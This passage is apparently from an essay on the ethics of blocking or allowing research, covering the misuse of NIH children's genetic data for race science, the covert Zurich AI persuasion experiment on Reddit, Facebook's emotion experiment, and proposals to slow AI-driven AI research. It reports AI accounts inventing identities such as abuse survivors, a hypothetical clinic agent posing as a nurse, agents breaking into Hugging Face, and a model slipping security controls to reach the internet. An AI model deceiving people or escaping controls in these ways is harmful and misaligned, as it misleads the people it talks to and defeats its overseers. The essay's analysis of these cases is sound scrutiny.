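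In *Two Millian Arguments*, Eigi (2012) looks for a solution in the work of the philosopher Helen Longino, who thinks that scientific communities become more objective by cultivating criticism from different points of view. This might reduce bias among scientists, but it would do less about bias among the public, who read the headline and never see the criticism.

### Proposals to restrict the research

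Janet Kourany, another philosopher of science, wants formal limits. In a chapter of *Science and the Production of Ignorance* (Kourany and Carrier, 2020), she argues that governments already restrict scientific freedom to protect other rights. A 1974 American law required ethics review boards for federally funded research on people, and a 1993 law required publicly funded biomedical researchers to include women and minorities in their studies. After several alarming virus experiments in the early 2000s, journals agreed to screen papers, and the government created the biosecurity board that later reviewed the bird flu manuscripts.

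Kourany proposes a similar board for social research, with leading social scientists and representatives of the public, including advocates for racial, ethnic and gender groups. It would give advice, supported by codes of ethics and guidelines for weighing social harm against benefit. She answers the objection that society is at fault rather than the research by arguing that the biosecurity rules also exist because of the world outside the laboratory. People would worry less about publishing the genome of the 1918 flu virus if there were no terrorists.

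Kourany's best evidence of harm comes from experiments in which women did worse at mathematics after reading that genes explain women's underachievement. She concludes that such claims have held back most women and many minority men for centuries, which might add up to more harm than the virus research poses. But the wider research on how stereotypes affect test results has not held up well. A 2018 study of more than 2,000 Dutch secondary school students, with methods registered in advance, found that reminding girls of the stereotype did not lower their mathematics scores. People can suffer from being called inferior without doing worse on a test, but nobody has measured that harm well enough to weigh it against a possible pandemic.

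The precedents also fit imperfectly. Ethics review boards protect the people in a study, and under US regulations they should not consider the possible long-range effects of the resulting knowledge on public policy. The biosecurity rules are a closer match because they concern what readers do with information. They still differ from this case because criticism can expose a false claim about group intelligence but cannot make a virus recipe safer. Kourany would reply that critics have been exposing such claims for centuries and people keep making them.

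A working group convened by the Hastings Center, an American bioethics institute, concluded in 2023 that studies comparing racial, ethnic or similar groups on sensitive traits need a compelling justification before anyone conducts, funds or publishes them. All members agreed that a study's design must at least be able to produce valid results, but only some would also require its likely social benefits to outweigh its risks. This disagreement makes little practical difference for now, because current methods cannot separate genetic from environmental effects well enough to produce valid results. It would matter if the methods improved. The members disagreed about how likely that was but, as Undark reports, agreed that the social harms could be vast.

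In August 2022 the journal *Nature Human Behaviour* issued guidance that lets editors request changes to a paper, or refuse it, if it could reasonably be perceived to undermine the rights and dignity of a human group. In City Journal that year, the psychologist James Lee called this a decision not to publish studies "that show the wrong kind of differences". That overstates the guidance, which also covers language and assumptions and does not forbid particular findings. But Lee had reason to worry, because a test of what people could perceive gives editors wide discretion and authors little idea how to satisfy it.

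### The case for leaving the question open

The philosopher Nathan Cofnas is the best-known recent defender of this research. In *Science Is Not Always “Self-Correcting”*, Cofnas (2016) argues that scholars often reject theories about group differences on openly moral grounds, whatever the evidence. If so, agreement among scholars is weaker evidence than it looks. Cofnas (2020) warns that policies based on purely environmental explanations may fail, and that society has not worked out how to respond morally if scientists find genetic differences.

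Cofnas has urged conservatives to accept "race realism", which Singer (2024) describes as the view that heredity plays a role in existing social and economic differences between groups. He is therefore not a neutral advocate of inquiry, but that does not refute his arguments. His point about moral preparation is good, because equal rights should never have depended on equal test scores. His argument about policy is weaker, because a government can try a reading programme to find out whether it works, without knowing why groups differed beforehand.

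Chirimuuta and Dietrich, in *Countenancing Segregation Based on Imaginary Science*, regretted that the online debate over Cofnas's 2020 article had focused on whether the journal should retract it. They recommended that such papers be "ignored". Other academics have opposed Cofnas himself. McMahan, Minerva and Singer (2026) report in *Editorial* that more than 2,000 people petitioned Ghent University in March 2026 not to hire him, and that at least 45 of its philosophers signed a similar appeal, but the university still hired him.

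McMahan and colleagues, who edit the *Journal of Controversial Ideas*, take the danger of discrimination seriously but question whether preventing the research is the best way to avoid it. In their lead article, a pseudonymous author argues that people who assume all groups have equal abilities will blame every gap in test scores on racism, and then discriminate against the higher-scoring groups to close it. This leaves out poverty, poor schools and the lasting effects of past discrimination, which could all produce a gap even where nobody now treats the groups differently.

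The editors also mention a survey of 470 American psychology professors. Their beliefs about taboo subjects varied considerably, and they may not have said publicly what they thought. This suggests outsiders should be cautious about claims of consensus among psychologists. The professors' beliefs are not evidence about genes, since few psychologists have better data than geneticists.

The strongest practical defence of the research comes from James Flynn, a political scientist who spent decades arguing against genetic explanations of racial gaps in IQ. He helped establish that IQ scores were rising over time, a finding now called the Flynn effect, while disputing the claims of Arthur Jensen, an American psychologist who thought the gap between black and white Americans was partly genetic. In 2009 Flynn asked readers whether they really wished that nothing had been written on either side of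 the dispute. Kourany replies that Flynn ignored what scholars might have achieved if they had not spent those decades arguing about inferiority. Both are guessing what would have happened without the dispute, but Flynn can at least point to a discovery made in the course of it.

### How the children's data got out

The NIH holds large collections of genetic data and decides who may use them. To get access, researchers must be tenure-track professors or senior scientists, have institutional approval, and explain what they will use the data for. The NIH has discouraged "stigmatizing" research that could promote negative stereotypes.

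In 2018 Bryan Pesta, then a management professor at Cleveland State University, applied for data on about 9,500 children in a Philadelphia study. He said he was comparing brain size and cognitive ability in men and women. His collaborator John Fuerst, a graduate student, had privately called this "a sneaky way" to get data for studying race and intelligence, according to *Genetic Data From Over 20,000 U.S. Children Misused for 'Race Science'* (McIntire, 2026, *The New York Times*). The NIH approved the request, and the two men analysed the data on a computer in Pesta's home.

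In August 2019 Pesta, Fuerst and two others published a paper claiming that among people of mixed race, those with more European ancestry were more intelligent, and that genes were probably the reason. Their only measure of the families' social and economic circumstances was the parents' education, so the paper could not rule out that the many other differences in upbringing associated with ancestry explained the result. Alexander Gusev, a geneticist at Harvard, called this approach "playacting at doing science".

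A month later the NIH ordered Pesta to stop work and began an investigation. About a year after that, with the investigation still open, the agency gave him data from the Adolescent Brain Cognitive Development (ABCD) Study, which follows more than 11,000 children. The NIH did not explain this decision to McIntire. In 2021 it suspended Pesta's access for three years, the most severe penalty it had ever imposed, and his university fired him the following year. In November 2025 an appeals court upheld a ruling that the university had fired him for misconduct with the data, not for his conclusions. Pesta denies misleading the NIH and says his work was sound.

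The penalties came too late to contain the data. Pesta told investigators that he had destroyed his copy but could not be certain whether Fuerst had made another. The group and its associates have produced at least 16 papers from the two collections. In one, Fuerst ranked ethnic groups by IQ using as few as 17 children in a group. Even if those 17 children were a random sample, their average score would have a 95% margin of error of about 7 points either way (1.96 × 15/√17, assuming the usual standard deviation of 15), so much of such a ranking would be due to chance.

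#### Whether tighter rules would have worked

The NIH now requires ABCD users to complete training and pass a test on responsible data use. The ABCD Study also requires users to belong to an approved institution and have no record of data misuse or scientific misconduct. The test would not have stopped Pesta, because someone who intends to mislead the NIH can learn the right answers. The institution rule would not have stopped him either, because he belonged to an ordinary university. The rule about past misuse might have kept him from the ABCD data, but only if an unfinished investigation counted as part of his record.

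Known failures to protect the NIH's genetic data are rare. McIntire counted at least 63 cases since 2007 in which data went to the wrong people, was used for unapproved purposes or became vulnerable to theft. The agency approved more than 92,000 requests in that time, or about 1,460 for each known case. The true number of failures is probably higher, because a federal watchdog found that the NIH lacked the resources to monitor all downloads. Even a low failure rate leaves a risk of serious harm, because one dishonest user can copy the whole collection.

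The restrictions may also have hurt honest researchers. Lee, who works on the genetics of education at the University of Minnesota, complained in City Journal that the NIH had denied him and his colleagues some data on intelligence, education and health, and had withdrawn access it had already approved. He said that none of these studies compared races or sexes. He gave no figures, so it is hard to tell how common such refusals were. Still, it is troubling that researchers who openly proposed to study intelligence risked a refusal, when Pesta got the data after describing his purpose misleadingly.

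Lee also argued that because taxpayers had paid for the database, the government should provide access whatever the research is about. He leaves out the people whose DNA the database contains. Several ABCD families said they would never have taken part if they had known that anyone could use the data to promote racial division. Their objection is a better basis for a limit than a general rule against stigma, because it rests on what participants agreed to and doesn't require an official to predict how the public will react. The study could ask families which uses they accept and write their answers into its terms.

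Those terms need enforcement that does not depend on trust. Pesta also uploaded the data to a foreign laboratory's website without permission. He could not have done that, or taken the collection home, if researchers had been required to send their analyses to a secure computer, as some specialists propose for pathogen data. The custodian would also have had a record of every analysis. But supervised access costs more and slows everyone down, including the scientists who have used these children's data to study addiction, sleep and social media.

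### Stopping research on disparities

In 2025 the political direction of the vetoes changed. Within weeks of President Trump's inauguration, according to McIntire, the NIH removed references to skin colour, ancestry and ethnicity from the description of stigmatizing research that it used for one large genetic database. It also began ending hundreds of grants that it associated with diversity and equity, including many on why some racial groups have worse health than others. It told some grant holders that their research relied on unscientific categories and did nothing to improve health.

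The NIH's grant terminations were a veto as defined here, because the agency objected to the subject of the research and often gave researchers no chance to revise their projects. In June 2025 a federal judge ruled the terminations illegal. In August the Supreme Court allowed the NIH to keep withholding the money during the appeal, mainly because it thought claims over grants belonged in a different court.

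The two kinds of veto also affect each other. Testing a claim that genes explain a racial gap requires good data on income, schools, pollution, medical care and discrimination, which research on disparities often measures. Pesta's group had little such data. If the government restores access for people looking for genetic explanations while stopping others from studying social ones, the published evidence will look more favourable to genetics than it should. That skew would be in the evidence itself, whereas Kitcher feared bias among its readers.

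People on both sides should be wary of giving officials a broad power to refuse harmful questions. Someone who welcomed the NIH's use of that power in 2022 might have objected to it in 2025, and vice versa. A rule based on participants' consent, or on whether a study can produce a valid answer, would be harder to repurpose after an election, though officials could still apply it unfairly.

### Reanalysis by AI

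Pesta's group needed no laboratory, and an AI agent could now do much of their work, including cleaning genetic data, choosing statistical methods, drawing charts and writing a paper. The results of many association studies are public, so some of this work doesn't require restricted data. According to Undark, scientists' habit of sharing has kept such data circulating with few restrictions. Once someone has a copy, only the AI developer and the publisher could still block the work, and both are easy to avoid by running an open-weight model and posting the result online.

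When analysis takes little effort, it's easier to find patterns that aren't real. If someone runs 20 independent tests on data with no real effect, and accepts any result that chance would produce less than 5% of the time, they have a 64% chance of at least one false finding. With 100 tests, the chance is 99.4%. A human researcher might tire of trying different definitions of ancestry and measures of intelligence, but an AI agent can try thousands overnight and report only the most striking results. Gusev thought the 2019 paper seemed aimed at digging through the data for something that matched a hypothesis.

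The same agents could help critics. A geneticist could have one rerun a published analysis in hundreds of other reasonable ways to see how often the result held. But a critic who follows the rules needs permission to use the data, and may have to persuade the NIH that checking a stigmatizing paper is not stigmatizing research. Data custodians could fix this by promising quick access to anyone who wants to test a published claim.

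According to McIntire, ChatGPT and Grok have also cited some of the group's papers to people who asked about race and intelligence. On X, Grok referred users to the research more than two dozen times in the first weeks of January 2026. Those are very few answers, and they do not show that anyone changed their mind. But a chatbot can make a fringe paper look like ordinary evidence, especially to readers who would have distrusted the website where it first appeared.

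### Silence or refutation

The leaders of the ABCD Study chose not to tell families about the papers. They said they had consulted experts and did not want to give hurtful reports more attention. They also raised the matter with journal editors and published guidelines for responsible use of the study's data. Not telling families was a reasonable way to treat an attention hazard while few people had heard of the papers. But posts based on the group's work later got millions of views, and families who learned about it from a reporter thought the study's leaders should have told them.

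Flynn preferred open argument to silence. In *Arthur Jensen and John Stuart Mill* (Cato Unbound, 2007), he drew on Mill's warning that people who never have to defend a belief, even a true one, lose the ability to defend it. Flynn thought the equality of groups had become such a belief among American social scientists by 1960, and that avoiding the debate would leave them badly prepared for the next researcher who argued as Jensen had.

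Refutation has drawbacks too. Kitcher observes that books defending natural inequality usually outsell the replies, and Kourany thinks the endless exchange keeps the stereotype alive. Each reply also introduces the claim to some readers. There is little direct evidence on which policy works better for this subject, and the answer probably depends on how far a claim has already spread. An obscure paper may not deserve a reply, but a chart in a post with 670,000 views deserves one, preferably from someone who can explain in a paragraph why it doesn't show what its author says.

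Silence is less useful for chatbots because the user has already asked. A refusal could suggest that the developer was hiding something, much as Kitcher feared a ban would, and the user could ask another chatbot. The developer could instead make sure its system explains why current methods cannot separate genes from circumstances and describes the flaws in any paper it cites. Geneticists can make that easier by publishing clear criticisms of the papers people are sharing, because a chatbot searching for a claim may otherwise find little except its supporters' work.

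## AI experiments on people who did not consent

The families in the ABCD Study had agreed to some research, though not to what Pesta's group did with their children's data. Users of r/changemyview, a debating forum on Reddit, had not agreed to any. To study whether AI can change people's minds, researchers who gave the University of Zurich as their institution secretly used AI accounts to argue with these users between November 2024 and March 2025. Critics objected to how the researchers had studied the question, but few objected to the question itself.

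### The experiment on r/changemyview

People post an opinion on the forum and invite others to argue against it. Posters award a "delta" to replies that change their minds, so researchers can count successes. The researchers' draft, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), describes how they randomly assigned each post they answered to one of three kinds of reply. Generic replies used only the post. For personalised replies, an AI model first read up to 100 of the poster's earlier contributions and guessed their gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics. The third kind came from a model trained on comments that had already earned deltas. For each reply, AI wrote 16 drafts, another AI system chose the best in a knockout tournament, and a researcher checked the winner for harmful content.

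The accounts often posed as people with relevant experience. 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users* counted more than 1,700 comments and reported that one account claimed to be a male survivor of statutory rape, another a black man opposed to Black Lives Matter, and a third a worker at a domestic violence shelter. Jaidka and Ahmed (2026), in *How Far Did They Go?*, used an AI model to label 1,532 of the comments and found that 43% claimed some personal identity or experience. The researchers also falsely told the profiling model that the users had "provided informed consent", according to 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*.

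| Type of reply | Share that earned a delta | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| AI, personalised | 18% | 13–25% |
| AI, generic | 17% | 12–23% |
| AI, trained on successful comments | 9% | 5–14% |
| Human | 3% | 2–3% |

The researchers concluded that AI was three to six times as persuasive as people. They had commented on 1,061 posts but discarded those later deleted, leaving 478. Discarding those posts can't alone explain the result, because if the three groups were about equal in size and none of the discarded posts had produced a delta, AI would still have succeeded about 7% of the time, more than twice the human rate.

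The comparison has other problems. Posters award deltas publicly, and nobody checked whether they still held the new opinion a week later. Invented life stories may also have earned some of the deltas, so the experiment can't separate AI's skill at arguing from the advantage of making up credentials. The researchers also profiled posters to personalise some replies, but those replies did no better than generic ones, within the margin of error.

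### Who could have stopped it

The ethics committee of the university's Faculty of Arts and Social Sciences reviewed the plan in April 2024. Retraction Watch's *AI-Reddit study leader gets warning* (2025) reports that the committee called the study "exceptionally challenging" and advised the researchers to justify their approach better, inform participants as much as possible and follow the platform's rules. The researchers told participants nothing and broke the forum's rule against undisclosed AI. A university spokeswoman said the committee's advice was not legally binding, but the researchers wrote in their draft that the committee had approved the study.

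The researchers also changed the plan after the review. The forum's moderators said in *META* (CMV Mod Team, 2025) that the committee had authorised arguments based on values, and that the researchers switched to personalised ones without consulting it again. By then the lead researcher may no longer have belonged to the university. The university told Swissinfo, for its article *How a fake news study tested ethical research boundaries*, that this person had left in September 2024 and started the experiment afterwards, and that responsibility therefore lay with the researchers. It had still issued the principal investigator a formal warning.

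The researchers told the moderators about the experiment in March 2025, after collecting the data. The moderators complained to the university and asked for an apology, a review of how the study was approved, and a requirement that researchers get moderators' permission before experimenting on users. They also asked the university to prevent publication. The committee's chair replied that it had no legal power to do that, and the university argued that suppressing the results would be disproportionate because the insights were important and the risks "minimal".

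On 26 April the moderators told the forum's 3.8 million members about the experiment. Reddit's chief legal officer called it "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level" and announced formal legal demands. By 29 April the researchers had decided not to publish, and they later apologised. The university said the researchers had made that decision themselves, but they had defended publication until the public found out. Everyone with formal authority over the research had either given advice or disclaimed responsibility, and the only objections that had any effect came after the experiment was over.

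### Facebook's experiment on emotions

In an earlier and much larger experiment, Facebook altered what 689,003 users saw in their news feeds for a week in January 2012, hiding some of their friends' positive posts from one group and some of the negative posts from another. In 2014 Adam Kramer of Facebook and two academic co-authors reported in the journal *PNAS* that emotions spread online, though the effect was tiny. People who saw fewer positive posts used about one fewer positive word per thousand.

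Facebook treated acceptance of its data policy as consent, but the policy did not list research as a use of data until four months after the experiment. Cornell University, where one co-author worked, did not put the study through full ethics review, because Facebook had run it and the co-author had seen only the results. After an outcry, *PNAS* published an expression of concern about the lack of consent, but noted that a private company did not have to follow the federal rules. Swissinfo reports that Facebook later admitted it had gone about the study in the wrong way.

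Facebook's defenders pointed out that the company chooses which posts people see every day, and that the only difference this time was that it learned something from the choice. The bioethicist Michelle Meyer and her colleagues found in 2019 that people often object to an experiment comparing two policies even when they would accept either policy for everyone. These points are a fair defence of much product testing, but not of the Zurich researchers' experiment, because hardly anyone would accept a general policy of letting bots pose as rape survivors.

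The public learned of Facebook's experiment only because the company published it. If companies learned from the outcry to keep such tests to themselves, it protected users less than it seemed to.

### What ethics review covers

In the United States, ethics review boards get most of their legal power from the Common Rule, a regulation shared by about 20 federal agencies. It defines research as a systematic investigation "designed to develop or contribute to generalizable knowledge". A living person is a human subject if an investigator, "whether professional or student", obtains information about them by intervening or interacting with them, or uses their identifiable private information. Intervening includes manipulating someone's environment, so altering a news feed or arguing with someone online would count.

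But the rule covers only research that a federal agency conducts, supports or regulates. Most universities choose to review their other research on people similarly. Where the rule applies, a board can demand changes or refuse permission.

It can also waive consent if, among other conditions, the study poses minimal risk, would be impracticable without the waiver and does not harm participants' rights or welfare. The Zurich researchers would probably have argued that they met the first two conditions, since they thought their comments harmless and said that disclosure would have made the study unfeasible. The third would have been much harder to meet, because the participants had joined a forum that banned undisclosed bots. The rule also allows researchers to deceive adults in brief, harmless experiments on behaviour without full review, if participants agree beforehand that they may be misled.

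Swiss law covers fewer kinds of research. The Human Research Act, in force since 2014, applies to research on human diseases and on the structure and function of the human body. Researchers need a cantonal committee's permission for such work. A study of political persuasion falls outside the Act, so the Zurich experiment went only to a faculty committee, which could advise but not forbid. Data protection law might still have applied to the profiling. Zurich's data protection commissioner was concerned about the profiling, but told Swissinfo that she first had to determine whether to investigate the university or individuals.

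Both laws also focus on individuals, but some of the harm was to the forum. Sarah Gilbert of Cornell, quoted in Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025), asked whether people would still trust that they were not talking to bots, and whether the forum could do its job if they didn't. A board that reviewed each conversation separately could find the risk minimal every time and miss the harm to the forum.

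### Four ways to run the same test

Suppose someone in the United States wants to test whether an AI account changes more minds about vaccines if it claims to be a nurse. The law would treat the experiment very differently depending on who ran it, even though the people the account argues with would have the same experience.

A university researcher would need approval, at least under the university's own policy. Using AI does not remove this requirement, because the researcher is still the investigator and the AI system is an instrument, like a questionnaire. Unlike a questionnaire, however, an AI agent can change the script after the board has approved it. If the researcher tells an agent to find out what persuades people, it may come up with the nurse when the board had approved something milder. The board would have to approve limits on what the agent may claim and whom it may contact,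 as well as the original script.

The Common Rule usually wouldn't cover a company testing its own chatbot with its own money, unless the company had agreed to follow it. Products such as drugs and medical devices have separate rules. A test meant only to improve the product might not even count as research, because it would not be designed to produce general knowledge. Consumer protection law forbids some deception, but it doesn't require anyone to review an experiment in advance.

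A private person with an AI agent would not answer to a funder, employer or ethics board. Cost would also be little obstacle. Sixteen drafts for each of the 1,532 comments that Jaidka and Ahmed studied, at roughly 300 tokens (word fragments) per draft, come to about 7.4 million tokens. At $15 per million, a common price for a leading model at the time, the drafts would have cost about $110. That excludes the profiling, the tournament and the time researchers spent checking comments, but a careless person could skip all three.

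In the hardest case, nobody sets out to run an experiment. Suppose a clinic tells an AI agent to get more people to book vaccinations. The agent posts on local forums, posing as a nurse half the time and a parent the other half, then keeps whichever persona brings in more bookings. This is a randomised experiment on people, but its purpose is to fill appointments, and no professional or student investigator designed it. Even at a university hospital, the employee who gave the instruction might not know there was anything to submit for review. In 2026, AI agents under test reached outsiders who had not consented, such as when OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a security evaluation.

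Whether an activity counts as research depends on what the investigator wants to learn. That made sense when people had to plan experiments, but a better test for AI agents would be what they do to people. An agent that deceives strangers in systematically different ways and records how they react should count as doing research, whatever its goal.

### Getting the answer with consent

In June 2026 researchers from the UK AI Security Institute, the University of Oxford and elsewhere released a preprint that studied much the same question with people who had chosen to take part. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), participants rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI system or a person, and then rated it again. The researchers did not tell participants whether they were talking to an AI system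 or a person, so the design kept some of the secrecy the Zurich team had wanted.

AI moved opinions 4.6 points further than elite competitive debaters did, even though the debaters had chosen the issues and done about eight hours of paid preparation. When the researchers made the AI write as briefly and slowly as a person, it only tied with debaters who had received extra coaching. They concluded that much of its advantage came from making more factual claims, whether or not the claims were true. Because they could contact participants again, they also found that the AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9 five to ten months later. Researchers could not have learned any of this by counting deltas.

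Paid volunteers may still behave differently from people arguing on a forum, which was the Zurich team's main scientific reason for secrecy. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Kalla, 2026) suggests that the team was right to care about realism. For eight weeks, some of the study's 3,160 participants used a chatbot that covertly argued against their view of an economic policy whenever the subject came up. Their attitudes moved by 0.034 standard deviations, compared with 0.36 after a single openly persuasive conversation. The experiment used assigned participants and a purpose-built chatbot, so it didn't require bots on somebody else's forum. Researchers can study covert persuasion with consent if participants agree beforehand that the researchers may hide a chatbot's purpose.

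Consent can make riskier studies acceptable. In *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026), researchers had AI argue for conspiracy theories. They warned participants that the information might be inaccurate, and gave everyone who saw these arguments a structured correction before they left.

### Who should have to prevent it

One remedy is to require deployers, meaning the people or companies that set an AI system to work, to get independent review before deceiving people to see how they react. The requirement could apply regardless of who pays or whether the deployer intends to publish. Because companies constantly compare web pages and advertisements, and no board could review every test, a workable rule would have to be limited to tests that involve false identities, sensitive personal information or a real chance of harm.

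Software could also pause an agent that proposes such a test until a person has reviewed its plan and decided whether it can contact anyone. In the Zurich case, the researchers changed their plan after it was approved, so reviewers would also need a record of the messages the agent actually sent. A hurried reviewer might still approve a plan that described the nurse and the parent as "outreach", so the deployer should remain responsible for what happens.

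Platforms can see activity that no ethics board would. Reddit told Research Live, in *Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study*, that it had identified most of the accounts before the researchers disclosed the experiment. This is consistent with the moderators' list, which showed 13 accounts still active out of the 34 that Jaidka and Ahmed report. But more than a third of the accounts were therefore still active at the end, even though the researchers were not trying as hard to hide as a hostile government would.

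Platforms could require researchers to get moderators' permission, much as the Zurich committee now intends to consult communities first. The moderators of r/changemyview say they would have refused this experiment, but they have helped other researchers who asked. But a platform could use such a veto to block research into its own conduct. Some valuable studies also depend on deceiving people who would never agree, and asking them first would ruin the study. In one such study, published in 2004, economists sent nearly 5,000 fictitious CVs to employers in Boston and Chicago and found that applicants with white-sounding names got 50% more callbacks.

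In *A Case For Ethical and Transparent Research Experiments in the Public Interest*, Gilbert, Zimmer and Matias call the Zurich experiment unethical but defend experiments done openly and in the public interest. A sensible rule would give private people more protection than organisations. Outsiders can reasonably test how an employer treats job applicants, but a person's reasons for changing their mind about sexual violence are private unless they choose to share them.

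Developers could train their models to refuse to impersonate people for experiments, but a model can't check a claim that participants have consented, and the Zurich researchers made that claim. A developer could ask customers for proof of ethical approval, but the researchers also used Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model that would have remained available even if every other company had refused them service.

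Disclosure is the simplest duty to state. The European Union's AI Act requires providers to design systems that deal directly with people so that those people know they are talking to AI, unless it is obvious. California forbids using a bot to deceive people in order to sell them something or influence a vote, which probably doesn't cover a forum argument about dangerous dogs. Labelling AI respects people's right to choose whom they talk to, but it may not make them harder to persuade. Hackenburg and colleagues cite research in which labelling messages as AI-generated did not reduce their effect. If so, the Zurich researchers had less scientific need for secrecy than they claimed, although the moderators would still have refused them.

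Jaidka and Ahmed think disclosure alone is not enough and want independent audits of how AI systems establish credibility. Audits could catch a system that routinely invents credentials, but only after it has misled some people.

### Whether to publish the results

The moderators argued that publication would reward the researchers and encourage others to experiment on communities without asking. Henry Beecher, an American anaesthetist who exposed unethical medical experiments in 1966, had similarly argued that journals should refuse improperly obtained data, however valuable, much as American courts exclude evidence that the police obtained illegally. Under the Declaration of Helsinki, the main international code for medical research, journals should not accept reports of research that violates the code.

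The argument for publishing is that the wrong has already happened, and suppressing the results wastes any good they could do. People may need to know that bots can win arguments while posing as abuse survivors. Withholding a useful result may also lead someone else to repeat the experiment on new people. But this argument holds only if the result is reliable and hard to get in another way. Dominique Sprumont, who heads a Swiss cantonal ethics commission, told Swissinfo that the scientific quality of the Zurich project was "more than dubious". Studies with consenting participants have since produced better evidence that AI can out-argue people.

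The decision not to publish did not keep the findings secret either. Retraction Watch kept a copy of the draft online after the researchers withdrew public access, and Reddit let the moderators release the AI comments. Jaidka and Ahmed then analysed the comments, arguing that ignoring such episodes does not reduce the risk. Their study was exempt from ethics review because they examined only public posts by bots. The main percentages therefore still circulate without peer review, which might have corrected them.

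A journal or public archive could instead have independent experts check such results, then publish a short report that describes how the researchers obtained them but does not credit the researchers as authors. Participants should be able to have their own words removed. This would preserve a useful warning while denying the researchers most of the reward. Publishing this way would be wrong if the report exposed participants, or if researchers could soon answer the same question in a study with consent.

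Refusing publication deters academics, whose careers depend on publishing, but not a company that wants the result for its product or an AI agent that has already used it to fill a clinic's appointments. To deter them, regulators would have to penalize using the result. The US Federal Trade Commission has already ordered companies to delete algorithms built from improperly obtained personal data, and a regulator could apply the same remedy to a persuasion system tuned on people who did not consent.

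## The attempt to slow AI research done by AI

Critics of the leading AI companies complain that nobody asked the public before starting research in which AI systems help to build more capable AI systems. Recursive self-improvement is AI researchers' term for the extreme form, in which a model develops its successor without human involvement. Nobody has achieved it yet. People who want to restrain this research fear that it would produce systems nobody could understand or control.

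### From a proposed ban to a six-week delay

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit, published a statement calling for a prohibition on superintelligence, meaning AI that would outperform people at essentially all mental tasks. The signatories included the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. They wanted the prohibition to last until scientists broadly agreed that developers could build superintelligence safely, and until the public strongly supported building it. The statement included criteria for ending the ban, as Alta Charo thinks a moratorium should, but it named nobody to judge whether they had been met.

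An open letter of July 2026 had a milder title, "Pacing the Frontier", and in September Dario Amodei of Anthropic used the phrase for his own proposal, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). He wanted to slow AI development without halting training because, in his view, AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly by helping to build its successors. He also feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable version of the swarm that attacked Hugging Face could take over the entire internet. He wanted outside evaluators to work inside every frontier company, companies in democratic countries to agree on limits, and governments to seek an agreement with China.

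The same month, OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models after one of them got past security controls and reached the internet without permission, according to Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?* At the end of September, six companies signed a White House accord on safety measures, which is voluntary and has no formal enforcement mechanism (Reuters, 2026, *Around 400 researchers call for international body to enforce safety standards*). On 13 October, around 400 researchers from 34 countries published a letter asking for an international body that would set containment standards for AI systems capable of cyberattacks and keep a registry of serious incidents. Their proposal resembles the Asilomar rules more than a moratorium, because research could continue behind suitable barriers.

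On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed pretraining, the most expensive stage of training, for its next model from November to January. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) also asked Congress for a law requiring risk assessments, independent testing and embedded evaluators. Under his proposal, an agency could block a model whose safeguards had not kept up with its abilities, and companies would have to wait before using a new model to build the next one. Hours later, OpenAI published *People must remain in control of the future*, which proposed limits on how far AI may surpass human intelligence.

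### How much of the research AI does

In June 2026, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reported that the company's engineers were shipping eight times as much code per quarter as they had from 2021 to 2025, and that Claude was writing more than 80% of the code the company merged. These figures are a poor measure of progress, because a company can produce much more code without improving its models to the same degree.

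METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, tried to measure the progress itself. Its staff spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing employees. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3. It is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration, and guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of it.

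Outsiders cannot fully check this, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said that publishing it would have shown other developers how to go faster, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). If he is right, the explanation for the acceleration is an information hazard as well as a trade secret.

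#### The evidence against runaway acceleration

The estimate depends heavily on the choice of data. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR gets 1.4 when it includes models from all developers, and between 1.1 and 2.9 under other analysis choices. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that the underlying index covers tasks that are easy to check, which may exaggerate the improvement, and that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. People still direct the research and use AI mainly as an assistant.

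Anthropic's employees estimated in informal polls that the newest model made them up to 12 times as fast. METR considered this very weak evidence, but even if the figure were accurate, the company as a whole could be only twice as fast. If AI made 55% of the work 12 times as fast and left the rest unchanged, the whole job would take 0.45 + 0.55/12, or about half, of the original time. Even if AI did that 55% instantly, the company would be only about 2.2 times as fast, so any further speedup would have to come from the work AI does not yet do well. That probably includes choosing and judging research, which agents did badly when Kirgis and colleagues gave them open-ended questions.

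Acceleration becomes a runaway process only if each improvement makes the next one arrive sooner, even as the remaining problems get harder. Suppose one doubling of capability takes 12 months and each later doubling takes 70% as long as the one before. In theory, an endless series of doublings would then fit into 40 months (12/(1 − 0.7)). If each doubling instead takes 10% longer than the one before, progress continues but slows. METR measured one change in speed, which isn't enough to tell whether successive doublings would take less time or more.

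Some academics expect nothing dramatic, including the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa, who told Scientific American that he expected AI to continue progressing and did not "really see the cause for concern". By contrast, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz calculates in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away. METR saw no major bottleneck that would stop progress over the following year, though it has little confidence in that finding. There is fairly good evidence of some acceleration, but the case for a runaway process still rests mostly on extrapolation.

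### Computing power as the point of enforcement

AI researchers who break a veto need computers, just as biologists need organisms and a laboratory. In *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2026) expect testing, rather than ideas, to limit automated science. In AI research, the most expensive test is a large training run.

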